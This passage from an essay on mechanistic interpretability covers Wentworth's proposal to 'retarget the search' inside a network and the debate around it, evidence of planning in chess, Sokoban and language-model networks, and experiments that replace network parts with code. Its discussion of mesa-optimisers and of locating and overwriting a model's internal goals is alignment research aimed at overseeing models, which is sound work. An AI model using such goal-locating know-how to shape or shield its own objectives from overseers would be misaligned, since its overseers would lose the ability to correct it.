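Wentworth's two diagrams are a harder test because their structure is small enough for a reader to know all of it. Suppose that in the current season $x_2$ is true with probability 0.1 and $x_3$ is true with probability 0.5, independently. The variable $x_4$ is true if either of them is, and $x_5$ is true 80 per cent of the time when $x_4$ is true and never otherwise.

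The chance of $x_4$ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the chance of $x_5$ is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. If $x_4$ turns out to be true, the chance of $x_2$ rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. If $x_3$ then turns out to be true, the chance of $x_2$ falls back to 0.1, because $x_3$ is enough to explain $x_4$.

In a program about weather, this means that a wet sidewalk makes it more likely that the sprinkler ran, until we learn that it rained. In a program about sleep, sleeping well makes it more likely that the bedroom was cool, until we learn that the sleeper had exercised. An engineer could check either program's arithmetic or replace it with faster code without knowing whether it was about weather or sleep. But nobody could tell from the code whether 0.44 was a reason to walk carefully or to plan a light day at work.

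More analysis would not help, since the numerical inputs have the same roles and groupings in both programs. The programs differ in what supplies the numbers, such as a rain gauge or a fitness tracker. This is the best support for Wentworth's second step, that structure doesn't determine reference.

Researchers already know what the inputs are about for most networks they study, since a language model takes text and an image classifier takes pictures. That is why an experimenter could look at two clusters of sentences and recognise gender. If the model had received the same sentences in an unknown code, the clusters would have been the same, but the experimenter could not have named them. Knowing what the inputs mean lets researchers work out what a variable refers to from how it groups them, but this works only as well as their choice of inputs. For example, if every tree in the test pictures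 is green, a tree detector and a detector of green texture will produce the same groups.

### A sorting routine with an unknown key

People can recognise some components but only partly understand them. These fall between MD5, where it hardly matters what the variables refer to, and the rain program, where the structure can't show what they refer to. Suppose researchers find a sorting routine in a network that manages a hospital's waiting list. The network gives each patient a number, the sort key, and the routine puts the patients in order of that number. The researchers can confirm that the routine never loses a patient and always puts the keys in the right order, and they could replace it with a standard sort that reads the same keys. They can do all this without knowing whether the key measures urgency, time spent waiting or the patient's ability to pay.

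Researchers can investigate the sort key by changing its inputs. Suppose three patients arrive at 9.00, 9.20 and 9.40, with severity scores of 8, 5 and 2. Sorting by arrival gives the same order as sorting by severity, most severe first, so researchers can't tell from these patients which key the network uses. A fourth patient who arrives at 10.00 with a severity of 9 would go last if the network sorts by arrival and first if it sorts by severity. An exchange test could also show which patients receive the same key, which would rule out candidate keys that give those patients different values.

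This works if the researchers think of the right variables to test. If the sort key depends mainly on a patient's postcode, and they vary only arrival times and severity, they may see small unexplained differences and dismiss them as noise. Knowing that the algorithm is a sort doesn't help them choose what to test, because an algorithm that orders patients unfairly is also a sort.

The kind of knowledge researchers need therefore depends on the question they ask about the waiting list:

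| Question | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Does the order depend on this component at all? | Its role |
| Does the network distinguish these two patients? | The key's grouping |
| Will a standard sort give the same order? | The routine's role, and how it reads the keys |
| Where will a new patient go? | The key's grouping, in a form that covers new patients |
| Is the list fair? | What the key refers to |

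Researchers could answer the fourth question by running the network, but to predict the answer in advance they would need a general description of the key, and for complicated inputs that will usually mean saying what the key measures. They can't answer the fifth from the routine alone, however well they understand it. Similarly, they could follow every step of a planner's search without learning its goal.

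## Finding planning inside a network and changing its goal

Someone who found a planner inside a network might want to change its goal rather than replace it with code. A program such as `find_route(map, start, goal)` can plan a route to any destination, and a programmer chooses the destination by setting `goal`. If a trained network contained a similar routine, changing its goal variable alone could redirect all of its planning.

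*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a way to make AI systems safe. Researchers would find a network's search process and the network's own concept of what people want it to pursue, then set that concept as the goal of the search. Wentworth calls this "just retarget the search".

### What retargeting assumes

The proposal depends on four premises:

1. Capable trained systems contain a general search procedure.
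2. The procedure takes its goal as an input.
3. Researchers can find where the network stores that goal.
4. They can write a goal of their choice there.

In the discussion beneath the essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that capable systems will contain a general search procedure. Shah called the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works and noted that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans, and changing the goal used to compare them might not produce better candidates.

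Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to be brute force. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. If one route has covered 4 kilometres with an estimated 6 to go, and another has covered 6 with an estimated 2 to go, A* extends the second because its total is 8 rather than 10. In a maze, the estimate can be the straight-line distance to the destination, ignoring walls. This method works for any destination, so the estimates can be recalculated when the goal changes. Wentworth also pointed to people, who can take on tasks as varied as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

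Even a network that searches may not take its goal as an input. If training always rewards the same goal, the network can build that goal into its shortcuts. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with fast methods for judging whether a move helps to win. Someone could change the search to maximise the number of pawns Stockfish has, but those methods would then be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Someone replied that such specialised systems won't be the general ones that pose most of the danger. Another commenter expected a retargeted system to be less efficient but good enough, provided it didn't face much competition from unmodified ones.

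Finding the goal is also harder if the network runs searches within searches. A system planning a trip might search for a flight and then for a way to the airport, and each search would have its own temporary goal. Changing the goal "reach the airport" would disrupt that trip but leave the system's general aims unchanged. Wentworth would change only the goal of the outermost search and let that search keep setting subgoals. Shah accepted that a learned system could have this structure, but expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller part.

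Researchers can write in a new goal only if the network has a suitable concept. Wentworth relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different learners arrive at similar concepts because those concepts suit the world. He expects researchers would have to build the goal from the network's existing concepts, and guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". They would probably also have to rewrite the goal repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming.

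Wentworth concedes that people could choose the wrong goal, and doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Shah objected that the method needs very good interpretability tools, whereas some other safety methods could use partial ones. If two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, for example, one could point out that its opponent's neurons for dangerous pathogens are active, even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

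### Look-ahead in a chess network

Experiments on game-playing networks give the most direct evidence on whether training produces search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine also uses a hand-written search program, but the team examined only the network, which takes one position and assigns a probability to each legal move. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens.

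The researchers needed positions that are hard to judge at a glance, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

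The team tested this with activation patching, one square and layer at a time. They pasted in activations from a slightly altered version of each position, chosen so that the alteration changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had altered, averaged only 0.55.

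One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of its 4,096 attention weights to zero, the one between those two squares, lowered the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks, and seem to help compute which moves a piece could make after the third move. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, to predict the third move. It correctly predicted where the piece would land 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

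This is good evidence that Leela uses future moves to choose its present one, at least in difficult positions. The effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares, and in an unusually high share of the puzzles they land on the same one. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varies greatly from position to position.

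*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead. If so, a researcher could successfully retarget the search and still see the old behaviour in some positions.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Researchers have a much fuller account of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks are recurrent and apply each of their three layers three times before each move. Their designers rewarded them for solving levels but gave them no model of the game or search procedure.

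Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they sometimes changed when they ran into an obstacle. When the team made the player stand still for five steps, the plans became better predictions of its later moves.

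To see whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. At each chosen square they changed the activations $g$ by adding the probe's vector $w_k$ for direction $k$, or for "never":

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers used vectors from trained probes to write "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Vectors from untrained probes did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials, respectively. In the first layer, the box intervention worked in only 56.2 per cent of trials.

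*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan can be read directly from the network's activations, without a probe. Each layer of the network contains 32 channels, which are grids of activations laid over the board. Many channels stand for a single direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will go that way. The team identified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. By changing the channels for box and player movement, the team made the player take a different action, which they had chosen, 88.1 per cent of the time.

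They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. Suppose a box is on square 2 of a corridor and the target is on square 6. The plan is to push right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network first activates the "right" channel at square 2, because of the box, and at square 5, because of the target next to it. One set of weights then copies the activation forward from square 2 to square 3, and another copies it backward from square 5 to square 4, so the two halves of the plan meet. Negative signals stop the activation from spreading past the target.

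Walls also produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along a path until a dead-end route fades and another can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values positive. This kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9 per cent in channels for nearer moves. If two directions are active for one box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the team removed the connections between two such directions, both plans stayed active.

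The mechanism has the main parts of a textbook search, although it works differently:

| Part of the search | A* | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | Positions in an explicit list | Activations laid over the board |
| Effects of a move | A rule supplied by the programmer | Weights that shift activation by one square, and negative signals at obstacles |
| What to extend next | The route with the lowest estimated total | Many routes at once, with straight lines favoured over turns |
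| Choice between routes | The shortest | The one with the strongest activation, usually the first to connect |

An experiment with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, shows the difference in the last row. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with a plan for each route, both two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect sooner, and the channels that hold the plan don't measure length.

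Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. They did find the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random weights. They also used their understanding to help the network solve larger boards. It had trained on boards 10 squares wide, and its plans faded with distance on much larger ones. Strengthening the weights that maintain and extend plans let it solve some of these, including one 40 squares wide, but strengthening them too much made the activations chaotic.

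### Planned words in language models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a language model as planning only if it represents a future word or concept, and that representation both causes the word to appear and shapes the words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". Using transcoders, they found features for "accountant" already active at "is". Removing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely in sentences the model had got wrong. These changes had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", the more common article. Only the largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably.

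The models planned less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Even the best model produced an ordinary rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time. However, the words the models wrote before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words had. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did choose earlier words to lead up to the new rhyme.

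In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, to find where they store the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a first line that had a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63 per cent of completions. Five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break, were enough to produce it in 57 per cent. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts. In the other 13 models, the replacement had almost no effect, because those models kept taking the rhyme from the rhyme word itself.

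A researcher could read the planned rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B and overwrite it there with no effect, because the model doesn't use that copy. Someone trying to retarget a search could likewise overwrite a copy of the goal that the model doesn't use.

### Whether any of these networks has a separate goal

None of these experiments found a variable that stores a network's overall goal and that researchers could overwrite. The Sokoban interventions changed the network's route or next move, but not its overall goal. In the language models, researchers could replace a planned word or rhyme, which is at most a temporary goal. Hanna and Ameisen don't think the models use one planning circuit for every task. They describe piecemeal abilities that larger models acquire first for common tasks, which is closer to what Shah expected than to what Wentworth did.

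Leela's training put little pressure on it to represent its goal separately, because it was only ever trained to get good results. The network has a separate output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, but editing this output would not give the network a new goal. The move and result outputs are computed from the same layers, and neither takes the other as input, so changing the estimate would not change the move probabilities.

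The Sokoban network comes closer. It has eight channels that mostly mark the locations of targets, and plans grow backward from those locations, so making an empty square look like a target might send a box there. But this would only change where the targets appear to be. The network would still tend to push boxes onto targets, because of the weights that start and stop plans, and would still favor short routes, because of how fast plans grow.

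Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and say they have located its learned value function. They argue that positive and negative values spread along a path and determine which path the network chooses, much as estimates of future reward would. That description is reasonable, but the same activations also represent the plan. A high value in the "right" channel means both that the box will go right and that this option rates higher than the others, so nobody could replace the evaluation without also changing the plan.

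Some changes of goal would therefore be much easier than others. A researcher might keep boxes off a particular square by writing negative values there, as the network already does for walls. Making the network find the longest route would probably require rebuilding the mechanism, because the plan contains no measure of length to reverse.

### Replacing the values and leaving the world model opaque

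In a 2025 forum debate about whether AI systems have to be inscrutable, some participants hoped that researchers could avoid having to understand most of a network by dividing it into a world model, which predicts what will happen, and values, which rank the possible outcomes. The world model of a system with more knowledge than people may have to stay opaque, because it will contain things they can't follow, but the system's values could be much simpler. One participant hoped to find a structure like AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts the results of its actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward, and replace the part that supplies the reward with something people can read.

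Changing the network's goal requires less than full decompilation, but researchers would still have to understand at least the parts of the world model that the new values refer to. If the new goal is to keep patients healthy, they would have to find how the network represents health and check that this representation doesn't stand for something else, such as short hospital stays.

The plan also requires the two parts to be separable. In the Sokoban network they overlap, because the weights that represent the effect of a push also help determine which route the network chooses. A large language model might be organised differently, but Qwen-3 plans piecemeal, with no sign of a single place where values enter.

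Reading part of the world model could still help researchers judge a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a map from the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moves through a grid, and tests whether its moves make sense on that map. An agent that walks into a dead end may have the right goal but an inaccurate map, and giving it a new goal wouldn't fix that.

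The division is easier to achieve if people build it in. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a model of its environment, and a hand-written search program uses that model to choose moves. Its designers know where the search gets its value estimates, even if they can't interpret the learned model. They would still face the Stockfish problem if they changed the goal, because the network that suggests moves to consider has learned to favor ones that served the old goal.

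## Replacing parts of a working network with code

Replacement changes a network's machinery but keeps its inputs and outputs, unlike retargeting, which would change only one input. Researchers can turn some small networks entirely into programs, but with a language model they have to replace a few parts at a time and leave the rest running. If the code does what the original part did, the network should work much as before. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because the code has to produce a definite output for every input, including ones its author never considered.

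### Degrees of substitution

Researchers use the word "replacement" for operations that remove very different amounts of learned material:

| What researchers supply | What it replaces | What stays learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written weights | The learned weights of some neurons, in the same architecture | Everything outside those neurons |
| Code for part of a component | For example, the attention pattern of a head | The rest of the component, such as what the head copies |
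| Code for a whole component | For example, a feed-forward layer | Everything outside the component, and often a fitted conversion at each end |
| An added module | Nothing | The whole network, plus the module's connections to it |

Hand-written weights prove that a person understood a circuit well enough to build one, but they are still a table of numbers. Code for a whole component is easier to read, but its inputs and outputs usually have to be converted to fit the rest of the network. A layer may take in 1,536 numbers at each position, while a readable formula has a handful of variables. Researchers usually fit the conversion to data.

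### What a fair test needs

A surrogate should face inputs that played no part in writing or choosing it, preferably including some of a different kind. Researchers should also compare it with simply deleting the part, since many parts of a network contribute little. If $L$ is the network's loss, the share of the part's contribution that the surrogate restores is

$$R = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{surrogate}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

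Suppose the original network has a loss of 3.00, and deleting the part raises it to 3.20. A surrogate that gives a loss of 3.05 restores 75 per cent. If deletion had raised the loss only to 3.06, a surrogate with the same loss of 3.05 would restore just 17 per cent. A surrogate that raises the loss more than deletion does gets a negative score.

Outperforming deletion is a weak test of a replacement, because crude substitutes that recover no algorithm can also do well. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaces a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Medium with the best-fitting linear map, a single matrix multiplication. For 70 per cent of the layers, perplexity rises by less than 3 per cent, and for four layers it falls. Each matrix contains about a million fitted numbers, and a person would learn very little from reading them. A program that replaced one of these layers and raised perplexity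 by 3 per cent would be easier to read than the matrix but no more accurate.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tried a similar substitution on attention. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, older transformers in which each word can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. For each head, they averaged the attention pattern over many texts and used that average for every input. They froze the models and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. With every head fixed, scores fell by only 8 per cent on average, and with half of them fixed, scores fell little or not at all. Models that performed better to begin with lost more from the substitution.

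The fixed grids did much better than deletion. On a task that involves picking out names, one RoBERTa model scored 0.92 with its normal attention, 0.89 with average grids and 0.57 with grids of zeros. A program that beats deletion might therefore still do worse than a fixed average. Each version had its own newly trained classifier, which may have made up for some of the damage.

The last requirement is a count of the trained parts that remain. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the code performs the computation or only passes information between trained parts that perform it.

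### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

Handmade replacements had an early success with the curve detectors in the vision network InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds these detectors over its first five layers. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which each respond to edges at a particular angle. Later layers combine these into rough line detectors, then into cleaner lines and crude early curves, and finally into curve detectors.

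At each stage, the weights follow the outline of the shape. A detector for an arch has positive weights from rising lines on its left side, horizontal lines at the top and falling lines on its right. The detector for the same arch turned on its side has roughly the same weights, rotated to match. Understanding one detector is therefore enough to understand its whole family, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

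The circuit has around 50,000 weights. One member of the team wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network by following these rules instead of copying the original weights. The team then measured how the handmade and natural detectors responded to synthetic curves. The handmade detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Synthetic curves are a favourable test because they contain little except the property that the team had explained. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, describes the natural neurons as largely insensitive to colour, brightness and texture. The handmade version reproduced the geometry of the circuit but lacked this robustness, so how the natural neurons cope with photographs remained unexplained. Matching responses to synthetic curves is also a weaker result than keeping the classifier's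 accuracy with the handmade detectors in place.

The list of detectors was also incomplete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder and rebuilds a layer's activations from a larger set of rarely active units. Gorton found more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the range of known ones and had not been apparent from single neurons. A replacement built neuron by neuron could easily have left them out.

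#### Standard filters and retraining

In *Neural Networks as Computationally Exact Logical Sensor Systems*, Henderson and Raley (2025) replaced learned image filters with textbook ones. Their small digit classifier had four filters in its first layer, each a grid of 5 by 5 weights. They compared each filter with 106 standard ones, such as edge detectors and Gaussian blurs, and substituted the closest match. They repeated this for seven sizes of training set. Without retraining, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 3.4 percentage points for six of the sizes and rose for the smallest set.

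Retraining the rest of the network with the new filters held fixed raised accuracy above the original level every time. With 750 training images, for example, accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent to 89.4 after the swap, then rose to 93.3 after retraining.

Henderson and Raley conclude that standard filters can be better than learned ones. That may be right, but they report no control in which they kept the learned filters and retrained everything else, so the gain may come partly from the extra training. The result before retraining measures how closely the standard filters match the learned ones, whereas the result after retraining measures how well the network can adapt to them. The network might also adapt to filters that do something else.

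### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads. They covered all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. The procedure for each head was:

1. Run the model on short, simple stories from a dataset called TinyStories and record the head's attention patterns.
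2. Summarise the patterns in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, which lists pairs of tokens and the attention weight between them.
3. Ask another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that takes only the sentence and returns the attention grid.
4. Score the function, show the language model where it did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version scores higher on held-out sentences.

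The library cost about $150 to build, or 9 cents per program. The team then scored every program against every head in the same model and assigned each head the program that matched it best.

#### The overlap score

The score measures how much the program's grid $\hat{A}$ overlaps with the real attention grid $A$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

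IoU means "intersection over union". It is 1 if the grids are identical and 0 if they have no weight in the same place. Suppose a head spreads its attention over three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first. The smaller of the two values at each token add up to 0.7 and the larger add up to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Each row of a grid adds up to 1, so a program that places a share $m$ of the attention correctly scores $m/(2-m)$. A score of 0.7 therefore means that about 82 per cent of the attention is in the right place.

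Some attention heads are very easy to replace with code. On the sentence `"He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile`, every token in one first-layer head of GPT-2 Small gives at least 96 per cent of its attention to itself. One line of Python, `np.eye(len(tokens))`, produces a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and would score about 0.98 on this sentence.

But the score weighs attention by its amount, not its effect. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, where it does very little. Researchers call these heads attention sinks. If a head put 90 per cent of its attention on the first token and used the other 10 per cent to find the subject of the sentence, a program that always returned the first token would score 0.82 but miss everything the head does for the model.

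#### The best program was usually written for another head

For 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for another head scored better than the head's own. In TinyLlama, this was true of all but one of the 704 heads (99.9 per cent). Switching these heads to the better programs raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama.

The language model was therefore not very good at working out what a particular head does from examples of its attention, but it was better at producing a varied set of plausible patterns for a search to choose from. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That fits the results, since a program for "attend to the first token" will suit any attention sink. However, any code comments explaining the purpose of a reused program were written about a different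 head.

The averages of 0.61 and 0.67 come from the appendix. The main text gives 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama, and does not explain why its figures differ. Hayes and colleagues also suggest that larger models are easier to describe because their heads are more specialised. But TinyLlama has almost five times as many heads as GPT-2, so each head could be matched with almost five times as many programs. When each head used its own program, TinyLlama scored much lower than GPT-2, so the larger choice of programs may explain at least part of the trend.

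BERT was the hardest model to describe, perhaps because its tokens can attend in both directions. The programs sometimes added structure that a head did not have, such as a diagonal band for one BERT head.

#### What happened when the programs ran

The team then replaced attention patterns in the three other models with programs, starting with the highest-scoring heads. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by only 16 per cent on average.

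Hayes and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, each head received a program from the wrong category, such as a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been swapped. This shows that the choice of program matters, but it is an easy comparison to win, because forcing a head to attend to the wrong tokens adds misleading information to the residual stream. (The categories also overlapped more than the team had intended.)

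The comparison with deletion was more informative. Replacing heads with programs worked better than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted, after which the programs did better. Hayes and colleagues think that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which the model can do without. A program may describe such a head's attention very accurately, but the model still working after the replacement is not evidence that it does.

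They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing up to 30 or 40 per cent of heads caused no significant drop in scores, and they conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. The comparison with deletion doesn't support this for GPT-2 or TinyLlama, because deleting heads did about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The tests could also miss small drops. Each set has 200 questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

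A comparison with fixed average grids is missing. Like average grids, programs that always attend to the first token, the previous token or the token itself do not depend on the content of the text. In experiments by Hassid and colleagues, average grids worked far better than deletion, although the models were of a different type. It would be useful to know how much the programs that analyse grammar improve on a fixed grid, since they come closest to recovering an algorithm.

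#### What stays learned

The programs replace only a head's attention pattern and leave its trained value and output matrices unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads makes 36 sets of query and key weights unnecessary, or about 3.5 million of the 85 million weights in the model's layers (4 per cent).

Some of the code also depends on learned parts. The programs could call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard parser is itself a trained neural network. A line that calls spaCy to find the subject of a sentence is easy to read, but spaCy finds the subject using another set of learned weights.

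The programs also read the text directly, whereas a head computes its attention pattern from the residual stream, which contains the results of earlier layers. If an experimenter changed an earlier layer so that the model treated a different noun as the subject, a head that attends to the subject would switch to the new noun, but the program would still select the old one. So even a program with a perfect score describes where a head attends on ordinary text, not how the model computes this. It meets the weaker, behavioural standard of faithfulness but could fail a test of implementation.

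### Rewriting part of a layer in English

An English description can express things that are hard to write in Python, such as "text with negative sentiment". In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether such descriptions are precise enough to run. They first replaced the feed-forward part of Pythia-160M's sixth layer with a transcoder of 32,768 units, only 32 of which are active at a time. An automated system then wrote a one-sentence description of each unit from texts that activated it.

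A larger language model, Llama 3 8B, then predicted how active each unit should be, on a scale from zero to ten, from the unit's description and the current text. These predictions replaced the units' own activations, and the transcoder converted them into the layer's output in the usual way. Testing this on 10,000 passages required about 327 million predictions.

With all the units simulated, the loss was similar to the loss with the transcoder's output set to zero, which leaves out the layer's contribution. It was equal to that of a Pythia model that had seen only 10 to 15 per cent of its training data. The transcoder alone, before any English was used, had already raised the loss to that of a model that had seen about 25 per cent of the data. When the researchers simulated only some of the units, chosen at random, the model did worse than with the transcoder's output set to zero.

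Most of the trouble came from units that the descriptions wrongly switched on. Even if Llama were right about 99 per cent of the units that should be inactive, it would wrongly switch on about 330 of the 32,768 units, ten times the number that should be active. The real figure was around 80 per cent, which would switch on more than 6,000 units by mistake.

Paulo and Belrose reduced the damage by rescaling the predictions for each unit to match how often and how strongly it is active. Without rescaling, the model performed as if it had hardly been trained. A typical unit is active on about one token in a thousand, so rescaling keeps only the most confident predictions. This removed many false activations, but also many correct ones. Rescaling worked better when they used the true distribution of activations on the test passages. The simulated layer then did better than using zeros in its place,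 so part of the failure came from having too little data to calibrate with.

This experiment is a harder test than the one with attention heads. An attention program has to spread a fixed amount of attention over a few dozen tokens, and if it fails, the head's contribution is wrong but limited. In this experiment, thousands of descriptions had to be right about when their units are inactive, which the people and systems that write such descriptions rarely check. A description like "male pronouns" may be true of every text that activates a unit even though most texts with male pronouns don't activate it.

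Even if this had succeeded, it would not have produced a small program. The simulator had 50 times as many parameters as the model it was used to help explain, and the directions each unit writes to the residual stream were still learned.

### Exact calculators beside learned arithmetic

The opposite approach is to write code that is certainly correct, even though it doesn't match what the network did. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) added a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B just after one of its first layers and left all the original weights unchanged, so the model kept whatever arithmetic it had already learned.

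The module has three parts. When the user's message ends, an input mapping extracts from it the digits of both numbers and the operation. For "What is 892 − 8?" it should produce 892, 8 and subtraction. A calculator, written as ordinary code for the same chip that runs the model, computes 884. An output mapping then adds this result to the activations at the following tokens, and the remaining layers turn it into text. Gates control how much the output mapping adds, so that it can add little or nothing when there is nothing to calculate.

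The calculator is fixed, but Dietz and Klakow had to train the two mappings, which was difficult because the calculator only accepts definite digits. A small change to the input mapping usually leaves the chosen digits the same, so the loss can't be used to work out which way to change the mapping. They therefore labelled every training example with the correct numbers and operation, and trained the input mapping directly on those labels.

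The alignment of the calculator's digit slots also mattered. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits from the left, so 87332 becomes 873 and 32. If the slots are aligned on the right, as in school arithmetic, the correct slots for 873 depend on how many digits follow it. Aligning the slots on the left removed this problem.

The modified model got 98 to 99 per cent of problems right on a benchmark of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers of up to five digits. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of added parameters and the same data did much worse. Adding a learned path around the calculator made the results worse on average, perhaps because the model came to rely on the path before the calculator was ready.

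Since the calculator makes no mistakes, the remaining errors must come from the learned parts around it. The module has 17 million parameters, almost all of them in the mappings. Dietz and Klakow confirmed that the module did not interfere with tasks without arithmetic, but only for sentences that followed easily recognisable templates. They leave for future work word problems, where it is less obvious what to calculate.

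The calculator makes the model's sums more accurate because it doesn't repeat the original part's mistakes, so accuracy alone can't show that a replacement matches the original.

Formulas extracted from a network can also be more accurate than the network on new data. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) trained a small network on one simulated path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, then replaced its central part with formulas fitted to that part's inputs and outputs. The network was more accurate on the training path, but the formulas had a much lower average error over 200 new paths, probably because they were too simple to reproduce what the network had learned about the training path in particular.

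### How errors accumulate

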